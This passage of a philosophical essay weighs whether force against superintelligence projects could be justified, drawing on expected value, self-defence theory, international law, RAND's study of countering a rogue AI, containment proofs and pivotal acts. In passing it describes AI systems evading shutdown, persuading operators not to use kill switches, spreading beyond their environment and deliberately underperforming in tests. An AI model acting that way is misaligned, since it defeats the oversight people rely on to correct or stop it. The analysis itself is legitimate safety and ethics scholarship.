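It may be better to ask for evidence about whether the act would raise or lower the risk. The mathematics student might equally well discover a way to make AI systems safe. Without a reason to think the harmful discovery more likely, the man should put the expected change in risk at zero, which is still zero when multiplied by 10¹⁶. Superintelligence is different because there are arguments, and some evidence, that it is dangerous. But somebody who wants to bomb a data centre also needs evidence about the effects of bombing it, however many future lives are at stake.

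People who expect a superintelligence to be lethal often object that the comparison is unfair to them. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, think extinction is nearly certain, so their argument does not depend on tiny probabilities. This is a good reply given their estimates, if the proposed action would substantially reduce the danger. It does not help someone who thinks the danger is very unlikely and relies on the size of the future to outweigh the low probability.

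### Causing the catastrophe it was meant to prevent

A strike might also lead to an existential catastrophe. Bostrom lists nuclear holocaust among the existential risks because nobody can rule out that a large nuclear war would permanently end civilisation. If the war in the example had a 1 per cent chance of doing this, the raid would add 0.02 × 0.01, or 0.02 percentage points, of existential risk. With future generations included, the raid would have to reduce the risk from AI by at least that much, which is 50,000 times the one in 250 million calculated above.

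This correction rules out the most absurd uses of the argument, but the required reduction is still only 0.02 points, far below the 0.49 points required when only living people count. The two thresholds are equal only if the war has about a one in four chance of permanently ending humanity's prospects. So someone who counts future generations and thinks humanity would probably recover from a nuclear war has a weaker objection to the raid than someone who cares only about the living.

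Political dangers may be larger. Preventing superintelligence for decades would take a powerful system of enforcement, and Bostrom warns that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try something better. If enforcement had a 1 per cent chance of turning into a permanent global tyranny, that alone would add one percentage point of existential risk. A ban that never ended could also be a permanent loss if safe superintelligence would have been as valuable as its supporters hope. An isolated air raid creates little of this risk, but it probably wouldn't delay superintelligence for long.

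### What stopping would forfeit

The calculation so far assumes that a world without superintelligence is safe. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and that a superintelligence that did what people wanted might prevent most of these deaths. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

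His simplest model supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching immediately gives people more expected years than never launching when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the medical promise. If a superintelligence added only 20 years to the average remaining life, the limit would fall to about 33 per cent.

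The 97 per cent figure compares launching now with never launching, whereas most people who want to stop superintelligence want to wait until it is safer. Bostrom therefore adds a model of waiting. Let p₀ be the risk of a launch today, m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and r the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. The best time to wait is then

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

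or no time at all if this is negative. With his death rates of 1 in 40 and 1 in 1,400 and an initial risk of 50 per cent, people should wait a little over nine years if research cuts the remaining risk by 10 per cent a year. If it cuts the risk by half each year, they should wait just under four, because the work is soon done. If it cuts the risk by only 1 per cent a year, they should launch immediately, because too many of them would die while waiting for little improvement.

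The test for the air raid should also count the lost benefit. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. On the generous assumptions that a superintelligence has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding and that success would stop all of these deaths at once, a one-year delay would lead to about 56 million expected deaths, more than the expected deaths from war. The raid's break-even reduction rises from 0.49 to about 1.2 percentage points for a one-year delay, and to about 7.3 for a ten-year delay.

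Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his analysis does not support any particular policy. If pressed for a slogan, he would recommend moving quickly towards AGI and then being ready to pause before full deployment, when researchers could study the real system and a short delay would improve safety the most. His models also leave out future generations. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter predicted that people would quote it in favour of acceleration despite its narrow assumptions. Bostrom, apparently, replied that he would not endorse the paper's way of valuing outcomes all things considered, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view.

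Including future generations makes the case for waiting much stronger. A few years' delay is a small part of a billion-year future, and Bostrom cites his earlier work to show that even very long delays can be best from this perspective if they reduce existential risk. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching AGI against the other existential risks humanity faces while it waits. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He adds that selfish developers who value their own survival should be willing to take higher risks.

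The comparison with surgery also obscures how people's interests differ. Bostrom accepts that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. A patient can refuse an operation, but a developer that launches a superintelligence takes the risk on everyone's behalf.

### Atrocities in the name of the future

Critics of longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a leading moral priority, worry about how believers might act on these calculations. In an interview with Farsight, Torres, a philosopher and historian who studies threats to civilisation, says that longtermism trivialises present suffering because longtermists expect the future to be astronomically larger, and that true believers could therefore use it "to justify extreme measures, including violence". In the title of a short book, Torres also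 asks whether the great tragedies of history were "mere ripples".

Peter Singer raised a similar concern in his 2021 article *The Hinge of History*. He wrote that Marx's vision of communism as the goal of history gave Lenin and Stalin a justification for their crimes. He noted that Marx had not foreseen what a regime would do in his name, and he did not accuse anyone now writing about existential risk of wanting atrocities. Singer is a utilitarian who judges acts by their consequences, so his warning is harder to dismiss as a misunderstanding of expected value.

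Haydn Belfield, in *Response to Torres' The Case Against Longtermism*, concedes that many criticisms of Bostrom are right, but argues that newer accounts of longtermism, especially Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, avoid them. *Remarks about longtermism*, another reply, argues that Torres confuses longtermism with one kind of technological utopianism. The distinction matters here because Stalin's victims died for a promised society, whereas a government that prevents extinction also saves the people already alive, which people can want without believing in a utopia.

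Still, the people who committed those crimes also thought they had good reasons. If leaders have often been confident that an enormous future good required mass killing, and have almost always been wrong, a leader who concludes this today has reason to distrust the conclusion. History can't prove the conclusion false this time, but it should lower the probability a careful person assigns to it.

### Why a consequentialist might keep a firm rule

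A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, can therefore have reasons to follow a rule against such acts instead of calculating each time. Suppose that a raid on a dangerous project would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point and save 82 million expected lives, that a raid made in error would save nobody, and that either would cause 40 million expected deaths from war. A policy of attacking whenever officials believe the test is met then does more good than harm only if they are right at least 49 per cent of the time. Officials could in principle allow for their own mistakes in the calculation, but people who are frightened, or who want a rival's project destroyed, are poor judges of how often they are wrong.

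Having more decision-makers makes this worse. Bostrom observes that when many parties with the same goals can each act alone, one of them is likely to take even a very unwise step, because one mistaken judgement is enough. If nine nuclear powers each applied the test for themselves, the most alarmed one would decide for all nine.

If other countries know that a government is ready to bomb any laboratory it privately calculates is too dangerous, they have a reason to hide their laboratories and refuse inspectors, which makes an agreement harder to reach. A firm rule against such attacks protects the trust that inspections depend on. It also gives officials a reason to refuse to attack when someone shows them a frightening estimate they cannot check.

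One objection is that a rule is worth keeping only for the good it does. If a strike were the only way to prevent extinction, a consequentialist who let everyone die to preserve the rule would defeat its purpose. One could reply that nobody will ever be able to recognise such a case, though that prediction might be wrong. A more modest reply is to write the exception into the rule in advance, allowing force only if there is strong evidence that others can examine, milder measures have failed, and more than one government has made the decision. Bostrom attached similar conditions to the strike he considered in 2002. A consequentialist can therefore accept the limited claim for practical reasons, without believing that the people in the data centre have rights that could not be overridden to save more lives.

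## Self-defence, necessity and proportion

Expected-value reasoning gives every death the same weight, whether the person who dies created the danger or was only near it. Most people think this difference matters. If a man is about to kill his neighbour, she may kill him first, even though one person dies either way. A second argument for using force against a superintelligence project is based on this right to self-defence. It holds that a company that endangers everyone threatens their right not to be killed, so they may defend themselves or one another.

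Philosophers have written much about defensive harm, but apparently very little about using it against AI developers. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, comes fairly close. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse. Häggström argues that the head of an AI company has even more reason for restraint, because he risks billions of lives and has asked almost nobody. This argument is about what the driver may do, and it leaves open what the passengers may do in self-defence if he speeds up anyway.

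### Liability and lesser evils

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) distinguishes two main justifications for harming someone. The first is that the person is liable to the harm, meaning that they have no right against it in the circumstances, usually because of something they have done. The jealous man is liable to lethal force, so his neighbour does not wrong him by using it, and the man is not permitted to fight back.

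The other justification is that the harm is the lesser evil. If a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, many people think an engineer may divert it onto a side track where it will kill one workman. The workman keeps his right to life, so the harm she prevents must be much greater than the harm she does. McMahan, in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, allows that averting a disaster might justify killing an innocent person who threatens nobody, but the killing would still wrong the victim.

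A raid on a data centre could kill people of both kinds, so its supporters may need both justifications.

### Whether a 10 per cent risk makes someone liable

Suppose a company starts a training run with a 10 per cent chance of producing a superintelligence that kills everyone. Nobody at the company wants this to happen.

On Judith Jarvis Thomson's causal account, a person is liable if she will otherwise violate somebody's right not to be killed, even if she is blameless. The company's staff are therefore liable if and only if their run would in fact end in extinction. This is little help to a government that has to decide before the run. If it attacked ten such companies, on average nine of them would never have killed anyone.

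McMahan and Michael Otsuka also require the person to be responsible for the threat, which means being of sound mind, in control and aware of the danger. McMahan's example is a careful driver whose well-maintained car suddenly veers towards a pedestrian. He thinks she is liable to lethal force because she chose to drive knowing that driving carries a tiny risk of killing somebody. A 10 per cent risk of killing everybody is far worse. But nobody may destroy her parked car because it might veer off the road one day. Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, similarly argues that someone who knowingly takes a non-trivial risk is liable to some extent if the harm materialises, though waiting to see whether extinction will materialise may leave it too late to prevent.

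A third account requires culpability, meaning that the person deserves blame. Burri favours this view in *Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm* (2020). She argues that responsibility for a risky choice is not enough to make someone liable, and has no weight if he did not know what he might lose by it or never had fair opportunities. The culpability account usually protects more people than the others, including the careful driver. Yet it may be the best basis for using force against an AI company, because taking a reckless risk is blameworthy even if it turns out well.

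Another example supports this. Five soldiers are about to execute a prisoner unjustly. Only one rifle has real bullets, and none of the soldiers knows which. The prisoner can escape by shooting any of the five. Each soldier has only a one in five chance of holding that rifle, but few people would tell the prisoner to find out who has it before shooting. The analogy is imperfect because the soldiers are trying to kill someone and the developers are not.

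People can deserve blame for recklessness without intending harm, but judging recklessness requires a standard of care. Drivers, for example, must maintain their cars and slow down in bad weather, but no comparable standard exists for building a superintelligence. Häggström thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system, and that their safety tests cannot show this because a sufficiently capable model could deceive the testers. He doubts that medicine's idea of informed consent can apply to technologies that affect everybody, since a single objector could veto any of them. But he thinks companies do need some form of democratic consent, which they do not have.

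Some leaders of AI companies would find it hard to plead ignorance. Scher and colleagues quote Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. An executive might plead justification instead. Scher and colleagues also note that Elon Musk has indicated that he takes part because the race would happen without him. If a careful company made extinction less likely by competing, it might be choosing the lesser evil. McMahan argues that people with such a justification are not liable. But every company can make this claim, and they cannot all be more careful than their competitors.

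Setting a risk threshold for each model is also not enough. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2 per cent chance of extinction in return for continuing AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release separately. If every release carried an independent 2 per cent risk of extinction, humanity's chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49 per cent. Yet a rule that made developers liable only for releases with a risk above 5 per cent would not make them liable for any of the 35.

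Liability to defensive harm can be a matter of degree. A developer who recklessly imposes a 10 per cent risk on people who have not agreed to it is plausibly liable to arrest and to the loss of his computer chips. The case for killing him is much weaker, since he does not intend to harm anyone and probably won't.

### Executives, engineers, investors and bystanders

Suppose one woman makes arrows, another dips them in poison, and a man shoots them at somebody. It would be strange if only the man were liable. By analogy, the engineers who write the training code may be as liable as the executive who orders the run.

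An engineer may be liable even if the company would otherwise have hired someone else. Similarly, if 110 people each pour a litre of water into a bath to drown a man, when 100 litres would be enough, each of them seems liable even though no one person makes a difference.

Unlike the people at the bath, many engineers sincerely believe that their work will benefit people, and some work only on making the system safer. Executives are easier to blame because they set the company's policy and usually see more of the evidence. An investor who knowingly finances a reckless training run resembles the woman who makes the arrows, but a teacher whose pension fund owns a few of the company's shares does not. Several philosophers, including Cécile Fabre, argue that most civilians contribute too little to an unjust war to be liable to lethal force, and the same could apply to the teacher.

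Cleaners, neighbours and the data centre's other customers are bystanders. In March 2026, Iranian drones reportedly hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) describes this as probably the first direct military attack on one of the giant American cloud companies. These companies rent computing to many kinds of organisations, so an attack that interrupts a training run could also interrupt a hospital's records.

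Killing even a fully liable person is not defence if it cannot prevent the harm, though it might be revenge. If a woman has already swallowed a fatal dose of poison, killing the poisoner will not save her. Killing an engineer who has finished her work, or an executive whose deputy will carry on, is equally useless.

### Necessity, proportionality and the chance of success

Judging whether a harmful act is necessary means comparing it with the alternatives, giving less weight to harm that falls on liable people and taking into account each option's chance of working. If killing an attacker gives his victim a 90 per cent chance of survival and breaking his arm gives her a 10 per cent chance, killing him seems necessary. This is much less clear if breaking his arm gives her a 70 per cent chance. Similarly, an air raid that would probably work can still be necessary if sanctions would probably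 fail, but it might not be if sanctions had a good chance of working.

The least harmful option is not always the one that kills the fewest people. *The Limits of Self-Defense* compares one option that kills three people, two of them innocent bystanders, with another that kills ten and is less likely to succeed. The usual test excludes the second option, which the chapter regards as perverse, since that option might well be better if all ten were attackers. A government might therefore have to prefer a raid that endangered many culpable staff to a power cut that killed a few patients in a nearby hospital.

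A government may also be responsible for its own lack of alternatives. A man who throws away his Taser so that he can only defend himself with a gun has a weak claim that shooting was necessary. A government that refused for years to negotiate would be in a similar position. It would deserve blame for refusing, but it is hard to believe that it must therefore give up the only defence left and let everyone else die.

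Proportionality has a narrow and a wide form. Narrow proportionality limits how much harm may be done to people who are liable, so nobody may kill an attacker to prevent a slap. Harm done to prevent extinction passes this test fairly easily. Most accounts count only the people a threat would wrong, which arguably leaves out the generations that extinction would prevent from existing. *In Defense of No One* (Bowen and Goodrich, 2025) argues that acting impermissibly can make someone liable even if it wrongs nobody. This could add to a developer's liability, though endangering eight billion living people is already ample grounds for it.

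Wide proportionality, which limits harm to people who are not liable, is a more serious obstacle. The air raid in the earlier example broke even when it saved as many expected lives as the 40 million that war might cost. But nearly all the war's victims would be innocent, so breaking even is not enough. If it takes five lives saved to justify one innocent death, as the trolley case might suggest, the raid has to save 200 million expected lives, or

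200 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 2.4 percentage points

Supporters of the raid can reply that it also protects the people who might die in the war, so those people might accept it. This is a good reply if the raid reduces each person's overall risk of death, but a war would be much more dangerous for people in some countries than in others.

Some people may not want the protection. Jonathan Parry argues that when people validly refuse to be defended, the defender must not count the benefit to them. Someone dying of a disease that a superintelligence might cure could refuse for that reason. If 40 per cent of humanity refused, the raid would have to reduce the risk by about 4.1 points. Critics object that this could let some people veto the rescue of others.

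In *Risky Killing*, Lazar argues that killing an innocent person is a graver wrong the more likely the killer thought it was that the victim was innocent. In the hypothetical search for dangerous data centres, only 8 per cent of first alarms were correct. An official who knew this and ordered a bombing after one alarm could not excuse deaths at a harmless site as bad luck.

The ethics of war also requires a reasonable prospect of success. *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (Renic, 2026) examines this principle, among others. Individual self-defence may be more permissive. Many people think a man surrounded by killers may shoot one of them even if he is certain to die, perhaps because he is defending his honour. This might excuse a hopeless last stand against culpable people, but it would not justify killing bystanders in a raid that everyone knew would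 fail.

### Whether imminence can be dropped

Defenders normally have to wait until an attack is imminent. Force against an imminent attack is called pre-emptive, while force against a danger that may arise later is called preventive. A strike on a training run would usually be preventive, since the system may be months or years from being able to harm anyone.

The main reason for waiting until a threat is imminent is that a milder solution may turn up. If that is the only reason, imminence is just a sign that force is necessary, and a defender may act earlier when waiting would leave her helpless. Suppose a kidnapper tells a woman he will kill her on Friday. He falls asleep on Monday, and she will have no other chance to resist. It would be absurd to make her wait until Friday. Similarly, if nobody could stop a finished superintelligence, the last chance to act would come before it existed.

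Kimberly Ferzan defends imminence as a separate condition for self-defence, because it marks the point at which someone becomes an aggressor. Before then, a defender is acting on a prediction about someone else's choices. This objection to acting early is weaker in the case of AI developers, because their training run could lead to disaster without anyone making a further choice to do harm.

The better objection is that governments know much less than the woman does. She knows what her captor intends, when he will act and that she will get no second chance. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it wrote only that the model was "probably" unable to replicate itself and gather resources, and that more research was needed. A government that took such doubts as a sign that this was its last chance to act could have attacked then, and after every major release since.

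It therefore seems reasonable to drop the imminence requirement only if an equally demanding one replaces it. The attacker would need strong evidence, which others could examine, that this project would probably be lethal and that any later attempt to stop it would fail.

### The law between states

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another's territory or political independence. According to the Law Gazette, the only justification for armed force without the Security Council's approval is Article 51, which preserves the right to self-defence. The article applies "if an armed attack occurs".

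Some lawyers think states may also act just before an attack, citing the Caroline case. In 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River into the United States, set fire to the *Caroline*, a steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada, and sent it towards the falls. Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Even then, he wrote, its response could not be unreasonable or excessive.

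A raid on a training run would meet neither standard. Training a model is not an armed attack, and a government that bombs a data centre after months of warnings has had time to deliberate.

States and scholars have tried to widen these rules. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and the Security Council condemned the raid. In 2002 the Bush administration argued that states should adapt the idea of an imminent threat to account for terrorists and weapons of mass destruction. Grimal and Pollard (2023) defend the use of force against some grave threats that are not imminent. A common worry is that powerful states would abuse such an exception. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* criticises the American strikes on Iran in 2026 as part of a deliberate pattern of treating the prohibition on force as optional.

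The Security Council can authorise force against a threat to peace before any attack occurs, and it could decide that a superintelligence project is such a threat. But the United States and China, home to most of the leading projects, can each veto its decisions.

A government acting within its own borders does not need to invoke Article 51, because it can use its police. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that under human rights law, police may usually use lethal force only against an imminent threat to life, and only when absolutely necessary. Confiscating chips or arresting an executive is therefore much easier to justify than shooting one. The paper also argues that no legitimate purpose, such as medical research or national defence, could justify developing AI if the result were human extinction. This argument supports a duty on governments to regulate companies at home,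 but it does not permit foreign governments to bomb those companies.

### Supreme emergency

Most writers on just war say soldiers must never deliberately attack civilians, however useful it might be. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer allowed an exception for a "supreme emergency", a phrase he took from Winston Churchill. The danger must be imminent and far worse than an ordinary defeat. Walzer thought Britain might have been in this position when it faced Nazi Germany almost alone and had no effective weapon except its bombers. By the time British bombers destroyed Dresden in 1945, the emergency was long over, and he condemned the raid.

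Supreme emergency is the nearest thing in just war theory to "any means necessary", but it still requires the act to be a last resort with some chance of averting the disaster. Walzer also thought that the victims of such an act keep their rights, so a leader who orders it does wrong and must bear the guilt, even if he was right to give the order.

Human extinction would clearly be terrible enough to qualify for the supreme emergency exception, but imminence is harder to show, for the same reasons as before. Many attacks on a project, such as destroying chips in an empty building, would not need the exception because they do not target civilians. A government would need it to bomb the district where the engineers and their families lived. It would then have to show that nothing less would prevent extinction, which is very unlikely when so many other people could continue the work.

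The philosopher C. A. J. Coady objects that Walzer's exception favours states. If a government may kill civilians to save its political community, a group without a state could claim the same excuse for terrorism when its own community faces destruction. Coady would rather keep the prohibition absolute, partly because leaders easily persuade themselves that their emergency is supreme. Walzer himself thought that nuclear weapons had made supreme emergency a permanent condition. If the threat of superintelligence lasted for decades, governments could claim the exception for just as long, and the protection of civilians would mean little.

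### Making preventive force accountable

Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed a different remedy in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), arguing that preventive force can be legitimate if institutions hold the states that use it accountable. States proposing an attack would first have to present their evidence to the Security Council. After an attack, an impartial body would examine whether the facts supported their case, and the states would face penalties if it found against them. If the Council failed to act, the states could turn to a coalition of democratic states with similar rules.

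This would discourage governments from exaggerating the danger and require them to persuade other countries before attacking. But the review would work less well for superintelligence than for most weapons. After a strike, inspectors can look for a stock of nerve gas. In a bombed data centre, they might confirm that the company had used a forbidden amount of computing power, but they could not establish that its model would have killed everyone. Attackers might therefore go unpunished for a false alarm or be punished for a strike that saved the world. Giving democracies fallback authority would also be a poor basis for cooperation with China, which would hardly accept that a coalition of democracies could approve an attack on its laboratories.

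Buchanan and Keohane's proposal supports a limited claim, subject to an unusually strict test of legitimate authority. The Charter and the Caroline standard do not support even a limited preventive strike without Security Council approval. The causal and responsibility accounts of liability could justify force only against a project that really would have been lethal. The culpability account could justify at least arrests and the destruction of chips when developers had been reckless. Lesser-evil reasoning could justify harming bystanders too, but only to prevent something much worse. Supreme emergency comes closest to the strong claim, because it allows a government to kill innocent people on purpose. But it does not permit every effective means, and Walzer did not extend it to individuals acting on their own.

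## Stopping a system that already exists

Taken literally, the claim that a superintelligent system must be stopped is about software that is already running. An ordinary AI system is easy to stop. In NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*, Nicolas Papernot, who studies computer security at the University of Toronto, explains that whoever deployed an AI agent can cut off its computing power. This becomes much harder once the program has acted outside its original environment. If it had spread like a computer worm, people would have to interrupt the copies on every device at the same time. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), powerful systems already run on many machines, so they have no single off switch, and researchers don't know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

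Some politicians want emergency switches anyway. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered a panel of experts in September 2026 to consider them for advanced AI, while a federal bill requiring them had stalled. Papernot warns that using such a switch will become more disruptive as businesses and public services come to depend on AI, because cutting the computing power would stop their work too. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, doubts that anyone would be willing to use one. Business Today's *A kill switch won’t save us from rogue AI, tech leaders say* quotes him as saying that a superintelligence could persuade the people in charge of the switch not to use it.

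### The timing problem

Whether people could stop a superintelligence depends heavily on what the word means. Under the Sanders and Casar summary, a system qualifies if it matches people across a broad range of tasks. The owner of such a system could probably turn it off. *Levels of AGI* requires only that a system be slightly better than every living person, and such a system might still lose to governments and companies working together. MIRI's draft treaty defines a superintelligence as a system that could destroy humanity, so almost by definition, people would fail to stop one that tried.

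The more capable a system must be to count as a superintelligence, the less likely people are to be able to stop one, and the earlier they have to act. But the evidence is weaker earlier on. Before a training run, officials have only a count of chips and a forecast. If they wait until a machine has begun attacking people, they will have direct evidence of the danger but may have no way to stop it.

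As an invented example, suppose that 20 projects look alike and one of them will produce a lethal superintelligence. A coalition that acts against all 20 before training has an 80 per cent chance of stopping the lethal one, but it also attacks 19 harmless projects. If the coalition waits until a system's behaviour reveals its goals, it will know which project to stop and can spare the other 19, but it might have only a 2 per cent chance of succeeding.

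The best time to stop a system would be after it had shown that it was dangerous but while it was still weak enough to stop. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were at that stage. There may be many more such warnings if abilities grow gradually, but few if they jump or if capable systems hide what they can do. The evidence may also be unclear after an attack has started. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of the main things they needed to do was establish who was responsible.

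The problem is less severe while the machine still depends on people to run its power stations and chip factories. But it could still misjudge its position and kill everybody. As the research group AI Impacts points out in a post, both sides can lose a conflict.

### RAND's study of last resorts

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, has examined what a government could do if a rogue AI had already spread around the world. He told Vox (*How to kill a rogue AI*, 2026) that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without considering whether they would work. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assumes an extreme case in which an AI threatens catastrophe and can survive without human maintainers. It considers three measures that the United States could conceivably take alone, quickly and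 with global effect. It leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI.

The most destructive measure is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulses damage electronics and power supplies. This would also do enormous harm to people, who depend on the same infrastructure for electricity and telephones. Other nuclear powers might think they were under attack and retaliate. Nobody can predict how many of the AI's computers would fail. Vermeer argues that the attack would make sense only if it hurt the AI's ability to threaten humanity more than it hurt humanity's ability to respond.

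Shutting down the internet would make it harder for copies of the AI to spread and coordinate, but it would also disrupt finance, public safety, traffic control and much else. The internet has no central switch, and Vermeer doubts that any one country could shut it down completely. A capable AI might also find other ways to communicate. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it from infected machines without using the internet to organise the work.

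The third option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. Some would multiply and use up the computing power it needs, while others would find its copies and delete them. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work than the other two options, and it would do less damage. The defending programs might also have an advantage, since their owners could give them whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. But nobody has built such programs, and if they needed as much independence as the rogue AI to beat it, their owners might lose control of them too.

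Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution, and that even combining them might not be enough. He recommends above all preventing such a crisis, and also planning with other countries in advance, which could make quick local responses possible. His study is preliminary and covers only three measures in a deliberately severe scenario, so it does not show that nothing could work. But it gives reason to doubt that a government acting on the strong claim could always save humanity, however ruthless it was.

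If extinction is otherwise certain, the expected-value argument favours even an attack that will probably fail, as long as the attack could not make things worse. The argument therefore doesn't cover the nuclear option, which could make things worse.

Another RAND paper, discussed in *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on an effective altruism forum, is more optimistic about defence. It predicts that engineers will be able to design practical safeguards for American infrastructure against attacks by a superintelligence. These would be meant to prevent harm even if nobody could shut the machine down. They would also help against a superintelligence that obeyed a hostile state or a criminal. The two RAND papers are compatible, because Vermeer asked what a government could do at short notice, whereas these safeguards need preparation.

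### Whether mathematics rules out containment

Some computer scientists have argued that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) bases its proof on the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever.

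Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no method can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will stop or run for ever. If such a method existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the method to itself and then does the opposite of what the method predicts, so the prediction would be wrong.

Now suppose that somebody had a perfect harm checker, which could tell for every program and input whether running them would harm people. Take any program T with any input I, and write a new program, HaltHarm, with two steps:

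1. Run T on I, cut off from the outside world.
2. Harm people.

HaltHarm gets to its second step only if T stops. Therefore

HaltHarm harms people if and only if T halts on I

and anyone with the harm checker could use it to solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, there can be no perfect harm checker. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as preventing a system from acting when there is reason to predict harm and allowing it to act otherwise. They also assume that a superintelligence can run any program that a computer could, and conclude that no procedure can guarantee containment.

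The proof that no perfect checker exists is sound, but it doesn't show that any particular system is unstoppable. People can often find the answer for one program even though no method works for every program. The paper discusses busy beavers, very small programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. No general method can identify them. When the paper appeared, nobody had proved which program with five internal states wrote the most symbols before stopping, but an online collaboration proved it in 2024.

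The proof also doesn't depend on the program being intelligent. Nobody has a method that can check every possible phone app either, yet people use phones safely enough. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge this, but doubt that the same "practical safety" would extend to a superintelligence. Engineers can prove that some programs are safe by restricting what the programs do and what inputs they receive, as they have for train scheduling. A superintelligence would take in information from the whole world, and restricting it that much might make it useless for the problems people wanted it to solve.

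The paper's definition of containment is also stricter than safety requires, since it forbids blocking a harmless system by mistake. A guard who refused to run any program he did not fully understand would block many useful ones, but the theorem does not show that he would ever let a harmful one through. An operator also does not have to predict what a program will do before cutting its power. The operator's main difficulties are unrelated to the halting problem: copies may be running elsewhere, or the system may have persuaded him to leave it on.

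Alfonseca and colleagues add that people may not know when a superintelligence has arrived. Their argument relies on Rice's theorem, which extends the result about halting to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. This argument is limited in the same way, because the lack of a perfect test for all programs does not rule out a good test of one. The practical version of their worry, that a capable system might deliberately do badly in tests, is more serious and does not depend on the theorem.

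### The pivotal act

If people could not stop a superintelligence themselves, they might use an AI to prevent anyone from building one. Yudkowsky calls this a pivotal act. An aligned AI, meaning one that pursues the goals its makers intended, would do something so decisive that nobody could then build a misaligned one. His usual example is destroying the world's graphics chips, the processors on which most AI runs. He has called the example unrealistic, and uses it to show how drastic an act would have to be.

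The idea is appealing because it would buy time. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky thinks human science could align a superintelligence with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he expects developers to fail because they have to succeed on the "first critical try". Even if one group built an obedient system, a competitor it left alone might still build a lethal one.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch had heard dozens of people argue that the first company with a safe AGI should shut down every other project by force. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch (2022) agrees that AGI could cause extinction and that somebody will probably build a dangerous one if the world allows it, but he denies that a company has to prevent this by itself. He argues that long before a company had an AGI, it could show influential outsiders the surprising abilities of its AI, and they might then support regulation.

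Critch also argues that planning such an act does harm even if it never happens. A company that intended to destroy its competitors' hardware would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an enemy. Other organisations would not trust it, and as it grew, its own staff might stop trusting one another. Employees who left would spread word of the plan, and competitors would then fear for their property and perhaps their lives, so they would race harder and take more risks. If the company won the race, it would feel pressure to act before anyone could stop it, using a system that might be deceiving it.

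Critch accepts force in some cases. He thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI escaped onto the internet or a country developed one recklessly, but he thinks AI companies should not be the ones planning that destruction. His view is close to the limited claim, with particular emphasis on legitimate authority.

Yudkowsky replied that getting humanity to prepare for this sounded impossible in real life. He challenged Critch to start by getting something easier, a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. A commenter on Critch's post similarly said that "humanity should do something" is not a plan if nobody can persuade the United Nations to care. On this view, people who favour pivotal acts know that unilateral action is dangerous but are much more pessimistic about institutions.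 The commenter agreed with Critch that advocating such acts is harmful.

Another commenter asked why a safe AI would have to shut down its competitors. The commenter suggested that it could help people develop vaccines, deter attacks and negotiate agreements, and that its lead might grow peacefully. The commenter later conceded that a careful project might fall behind less careful ones because safety takes time and money.

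Critch's objection about trust is persuasive against a company that announces such a plan, or that employs enough people for it to leak. It is less persuasive against a small group that obtains an obedient AGI without having made such a plan. Still, destroying every graphics chip would achieve little if factories could make more, so the group's AI would have to prevent that too, perhaps for decades. The group would also have to avoid arrest by the nearest government, which might seize the AI and use it for something else.

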